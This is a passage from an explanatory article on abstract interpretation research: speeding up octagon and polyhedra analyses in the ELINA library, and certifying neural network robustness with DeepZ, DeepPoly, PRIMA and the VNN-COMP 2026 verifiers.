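|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jwgqbjzs | TouchBoost | 266 s | 98.5% | 14.2 s | 18.7 |
| crypt | DPS | 147 s | 77.8% | 34.7 s | 4.2 |
| Prob6_00_f | CPAchecker | 29.9 s | 79.4% | 11.2 s | 2.7 |
| linux_full | DIZY | 1,681 s | 27.5% | 1,244 s | 1.4 |
| matmult | DPS | 19.6 s | 0.03% | 19.4 s | 1.0 |

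The 146-fold speedup comes from analysing crypt with DPS, a tool Vechev helped develop that adds synchronization to parallel Java programs. Octagon operations had taken about 114 of the analysis's 147 seconds, and the new code cut that to less than one. The other 33 seconds went on parts of DPS that the team hadn't changed, so the whole run became only about four times as fast.

The choice of programs somewhat favoured the new code. All had at least 20 variables, and the four for TouchBoost, which analyses mobile apps, were the most time-consuming available. Still, people would want a faster library for such programs.

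### Polyhedra and ELINA

The team then applied online decomposition to polyhedra, where the potential speedup was much larger. Polyhedra libraries usually store each polyhedron in two ways, as a list of constraints and as a list of "generators", which are its corners and the directions in which it extends forever. Adding a condition is easy with the constraints, and a join is easy with the generators, so the library must keep converting between the two. The conversion can take exponential time.

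For example, if 20 variables each lie between 0 and 1, they have 40 constraints, but the cube they form has 2²⁰ corners, more than a million. Splitting the variables into 20 separate groups gives two corners per group, or 40 in total.

Keeping the groups up to date is harder than for octagons. A condition such as x₂ ≤ 2x₄ merges the groups of x₂ and x₄. The assignment x₂ := 2x₄ can move x₂ from its old group to that of x₄. A join can relate variables that were unrelated on both branches. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₃ = 1 on one branch, and x₁ ≤ 2 and x₃ = 0 on the other, the join contains x₁ + 2x₃ ≤ 2, which relates x₁ to x₃. Singh, Püschel and Vechev proved that a group can stay separate if its constraints are the same on both branches. Their algorithm merges the other groups into one.

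In the 2000s, Nicolas Halbwachs, who had introduced the polyhedra domain with Patrick Cousot in 1978, and two colleagues had already tried splitting polyhedra during the analysis, but their groups of variables were too large to help much, and they released no code. The ETH team published its version as ELINA, the ETH Library for Numerical Analysis.

*Fast polyhedra abstract domain* (2017) reports speedups of two to five orders of magnitude on all the larger benchmarks, with no loss of precision. The benchmarks came from a software verification competition and included Linux device drivers with over 50,000 lines of code. For one driver with about 500 variables, two older libraries ran out of memory at 12 GB, while ELINA finished in 4 seconds and used 0.9 GB. For another with about 650 variables, the older libraries had not finished after four hours, while ELINA took 2 seconds.

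The worst case is still exponential, because a program can relate all of its variables to one another. A driver called net_ppp comes closer to this than most, with 43 variables in its largest group even under the finest possible split. In the team's later measurements, ELINA took 924 seconds to analyze it, compared with 10,530 for the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), one of the two older libraries. This speedup of about 11 is far below the headline range.

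### A method for any linear domain

Octagons and polyhedra had each required new, hand-written algorithms. *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2018) described a general method for all domains with linear constraints. The method uses an existing transformer without changing its internals. Before each step, it works out which groups of variables the step can affect and applies the transformer only to those. The team also proved that this loses no precision under certain conditions, which the standard transformers for most practical domains meet.

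The general method was even faster than ELINA's hand-written one, by a factor of about 2 on average for polyhedra on 13 large programs, because its groups of variables were smaller. In a program with up to 1,272 variables, the largest group had 187 variables on average with ELINA's method and 8 with the general one, and the running time fell from 70 to 12 seconds. The 13 programs were demanding, chosen partly because PPL ran on them for at least two minutes. On the remaining benchmarks, the average speedup over ELINA was about 1.4 times for polyhedra and 1.2 times for octagons.

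Splitting can also make a more precise domain faster than a less precise one. For mtd_ubi, another Linux driver, the polyhedra analysis took 1.9 seconds, while the less precise octagon analysis took 532 seconds because its version of widening needed many more rounds before the loop bounds settled. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers should reconsider which domain they use for each task, since the precise domains gain the most from splitting.

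The methods described so far all preserve precision. In 2018 and 2020, the group used machine learning to find places where an analyser can give up some precision with little effect on the result. Dropping a constraint is always sound because it can only enlarge the set of possible values, but dropping the wrong one can make a proof fail. The learned part therefore affects how much the analyser can prove and how quickly, but not whether its proofs are sound. Singh reports in the thesis that this made the analysis faster "without significant precision loss". ETH Zurich's *ELINA* documentation lists one result of this work, a learned transformer called Lait, as a feature of the library.

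ELINA stores the coefficients of polyhedra as 64-bit integers, and when a number grows too large, it discards everything it has derived at that point. The result is still sound but may be useless. Splitting reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) lists eight programs on which ELINA's polyhedra analysis overflows. The paper also uses ELINA as its baseline, ten years after the first octagon results. In a test with zones, a simpler relative of octagons that allows only differences x − y ≤ c, the paper's new method tightened 135 of the facts that ELINA had derived, but took 86 seconds compared with ELINA's 15.

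## Certifying neural networks: from DeepZ to PRIMA

An analyser can treat a trained neural network as a simple program. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of earlier values and then usually applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which returns max(0, x). The network can be written as a list of assignments like x₃ := x₁ + x₂ and x₅ := max(0, x₃). It has no loops, so the analyser goes through it once and never needs widening. Analysis is still difficult because there are thousands of variables and nearly all of them are related. ELINA splits variables into independent groups, but this helps little here because every neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the previous layer.

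Testing can't replace the analysis because an adversarial region contains too many inputs. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If an attacker could choose between just two values for each pixel, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶.

In 2018 Timon Gehr, Martin Vechev and colleagues showed that abstract interpretation can cover such a region in a single pass. Their system, AI2, which Püschel did not work on, passes a zonotope through the network. A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are two such unknowns, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2e₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic does not track the shared unknowns, so it gives the looser range of −4 to 4.

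Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, but not ReLU. AI2 used a general-purpose join for it, which was slow and imprecise. Püschel joined the work with the next system, DeepZ. Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the join with a formula. If the input x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, DeepZ sets the output to

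λx + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new unknown. On a graph of output against input, this is the parallelogram of smallest area that a zonotope can place around the bent ReLU curve. DeepZ also covers sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computer's own rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

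### DeepPoly: two constraints per neuron

The parallelogram wastes space because its upper and lower edges must be parallel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, removed that restriction. Their system, DeepPoly, stores one lower and one upper linear constraint for each variable, written in terms of earlier variables, plus a plain numerical interval. For a ReLU with input x between l and u and output y, there are three cases:

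- If u ≤ 0, then y = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then y = x.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper constraint is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower constraint is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever leaves the smaller area.

Only the last case loses precision. For x between −1 and 3, choosing y ≥ 0 leaves a triangle of area 6 and choosing y ≥ x leaves one of area 2, so DeepPoly takes y ≥ x. DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3. DeepPoly's choice allows y to be as low as −1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Keeping both lower constraints would avoid this, but a sum of p such neurons could then have 2ᵖ lower constraints, and the analysis would soon become unmanageable.

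Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆
- x₉ = max(0, x₇) and x₁₀ = max(0, x₈)
- x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀

The network assigns the first label if x₁₁ is greater than x₁₂. To prove the network robust, the analyser must show that x₁₁ is greater than x₁₂ for every allowed pair of pixels.

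1. Both x₃ and x₄ lie between −2 and 2, so DeepPoly records 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.
2. For x₇, adding the largest values of x₅ and x₆ gives an upper bound of 4. DeepPoly instead uses back-substitution, which replaces each variable with its constraint until only the inputs remain. This gives x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 and then x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Since x₇ is never negative, x₉ = x₇.
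3. The same procedure puts x₈ between −2 and 2, so 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1.
4. The outputs then lie in [1, 5.5] for x₁₁ and [0, 2] for x₁₂.

These two intervals overlap. Subtracting one from the other gives [−1, 5.5] for x₁₁ − x₁₂, which proves nothing. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more variable and back-substitutes again. Both outputs contain x₁₀, so it cancels and leaves x₇ + 1. Substituting back to the inputs gives [1, 4]. The difference is always positive, and the network is robust on the whole region. (Working through the same network by hand with DeepZ's formula gives [0.25, 4], so DeepZ would also succeed, but more narrowly.)

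If the lower bound had been negative, DeepPoly could not have determined whether an attack existed or its constraints were too loose. Such verifiers are called incomplete, while a complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

### What DeepPoly could prove

Singh and colleagues implemented DeepPoly's transformers on top of ELINA. They tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, leaving out images the network already misclassified. The attacker could change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale where black is usually 0 and white is 1.

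DeepPoly had its clearest advantage on fully connected networks. On an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, it proved robustness for 69% of the images at ε = 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times as fast. On convolutional networks, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, DeepPoly was slower and the gains were smaller.

| Network | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
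|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected with tanh, 3,010 units | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | up to 35 s | up to 15 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,500 units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 62,464 units | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

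DeepPoly is slower on these networks because zonotopes make better use of the many zero weights in convolutional layers. Singh and colleagues wrote that DeepPoly was "always more precise" than competing methods on their benchmarks, but DeepZ did slightly better in a few cases. With at most 100 images per network, a difference of one percentage point is about one image. Training also contributed a lot to the 97%, since all the convolutional networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope analysis to make networks easier to certify.

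The team also gave the first proof of robustness to rotations that blend neighbouring pixels. For one image of the digit 3 and one network with 610 hidden units, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001 and then allowed any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the resulting images was too loose for a proof, so they cut the range of angles into 220 slices of half a degree, and each slice into 300 smaller pieces to tighten its box. DeepPoly then proved robustness in about eight minutes.

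### From RefineZono to PRIMA

Püschel co-authored four more methods that made the analysis tighter or faster. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab includes all four in its *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, which is also built on ELINA.

RefineZono (2019) tightens DeepZ's bounds with linear and mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer solver can avoid approximating a ReLU by treating its two halves as separate cases, but it is slow, so RefineZono sets a time limit. ERAN can also use such a solver as a complete verifier. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, complete verification took between 1.1 and 111 seconds on average, depending on the property.

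The multi-neuron method kPoly (2019) addresses a loss of precision that single-neuron constraints cannot avoid. In the two-pixel network above, DeepPoly bounds x₅ + x₆ by 3, but the true maximum is 2, because x₃ and x₄ cannot be large at the same time. Even the tightest separate constraints on x₅ and x₆ allow a sum of 3. Analysing the two neurons together yields the constraint x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2. Doing this for all neurons at once would take far too much computation, so kPoly works on small groups.

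GPUPoly (2021) runs DeepPoly on graphics processors so it can handle much larger networks. One of the networks the lab distributes with ERAN has 967,000 units, about eleven times as many as the largest network in the DeepPoly paper.

PRIMA (2022) extends the joint constraints from ReLU to sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. The SRI Lab reports these results for the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The "possibly robust" column is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

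| Network | ε | Classified correctly | Possibly robust | Proved by PRIMA | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 810 units, ordinary training | 0.026 | 947 | 820 | 428 | 301 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained with DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 804 | 775 | 15 s |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, trained against attacks | 2/255 | 631 | 613 | 483 | 176 s |
| CIFAR10, residual network, trained for provable robustness | 8/255 | 289 | 253 | 249 | 64 s |

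How a network was trained affected PRIMA's results more than its size did. PRIMA left 392 images undecided on the smallest network in the table, which had no special training. It left almost none undecided on the residual network, but that network classified only 289 of the 1,000 images correctly. ERAN's proofs are guaranteed to hold for the rounded arithmetic that computers use, except when it relies on the external solver, as its more precise methods do.

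### Verification in 2026

ERAN was not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and the French tool PyRAT third with 2,679.

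The leading tools combine fast linear bounds, like DeepPoly's, with branch and bound. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, one where the input is negative and one where it is non-negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give DeepPoly as an example of the bounding method inside this loop. Their new method splits on several ReLUs at once and skips intermediate steps, which cut average running times by 17–30% on MNIST and CIFAR10 problems.

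α,β-CROWN's developers trace it to CROWN rather than DeepPoly. CROWN is a similar method that another group published at about the same time as DeepPoly. Both approaches bound each neuron with linear constraints and substitute backwards. Both also allow a choice of lower constraint in the uncertain ReLU case, where y ≥ αx is valid for any α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly uses only 0 or 1, whereas α,β-CROWN searches for the best value by gradient ascent. PyRAT, Vibecheck and the Munich tool CORA still use zonotopes.

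SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds. It looks for an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple methods because several benchmarks excluded problems that plain CROWN could already solve.

Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished within 3% of the winner's score. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN. Several other tools did worse, including NeuralSAT, which came fourth and had 94 results marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A bug in a verifier can produce a false proof, so the organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

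The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. VGG-16's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools solved its problems. The vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

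A test by Kaulen gives a better idea of what is within reach. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained for provable robustness, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. Yet on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255, the better of the two networks classified only 57% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 35%. For networks like these, low robustness and accuracy are now a bigger obstacle than the verifier.

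Language models are much harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a zonotope-based check of whether GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token when its input changes slightly. The check multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but random tests and attacks showed that some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and the tests found no errors. This is useful evidence but weaker than a DeepPoly proof, because it relies on those tests to show that the factor is large enough.

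### How much of safety a certificate covers

The main objection to this line of work is that local robustness is only a small part of safety. A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one known input, so a new camera image needs a new proof. It guarantees that the label stays the same within that neighbourhood, but the label may be wrong. Bounded changes to individual pixels are also a poor model of fog, dirt or an unfamiliar road. Researchers who developed one VNN-COMP benchmark similarly write that real-world shifts in the data have been studied less than artificial perturbations.

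Verification researchers can reply that robustness is just the most common test case. As Singh and colleagues pointed out in the DeepPoly paper, the same analysis can prove other properties, as long as someone can state them as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues list several such benchmarks:

- Whether the power flows that a network predicts for an electricity grid stay close to the grid's physical limits.
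- Whether ACAS Xu gives suitable advice across whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds.
- Whether a safety certificate for a control system holds in every state the system can be in, and not only near recorded examples.

The reply is correct, but these broader properties mostly concern small networks. The networks in the last benchmark have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. For the large image classifiers in the competition, almost all the questions are about small perturbations.

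Verification also requires someone to write down the property being checked. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticised the field's standard format because it could not express many useful properties, such as comparisons between two runs of the same network. A new version of the format, released in 2026, allows such comparisons. But a format cannot help when nobody knows how to define the desired behaviour mathematically, as with most of what people want from a chatbot.

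One of the two networks in the competition's safeNLP benchmark recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The network has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and its input is a list of 30 numbers that a language model produces from the question. The benchmark's designers generate rewordings of each question, treat the resulting lists as points and draw a box around them. The verifier's task is to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box.
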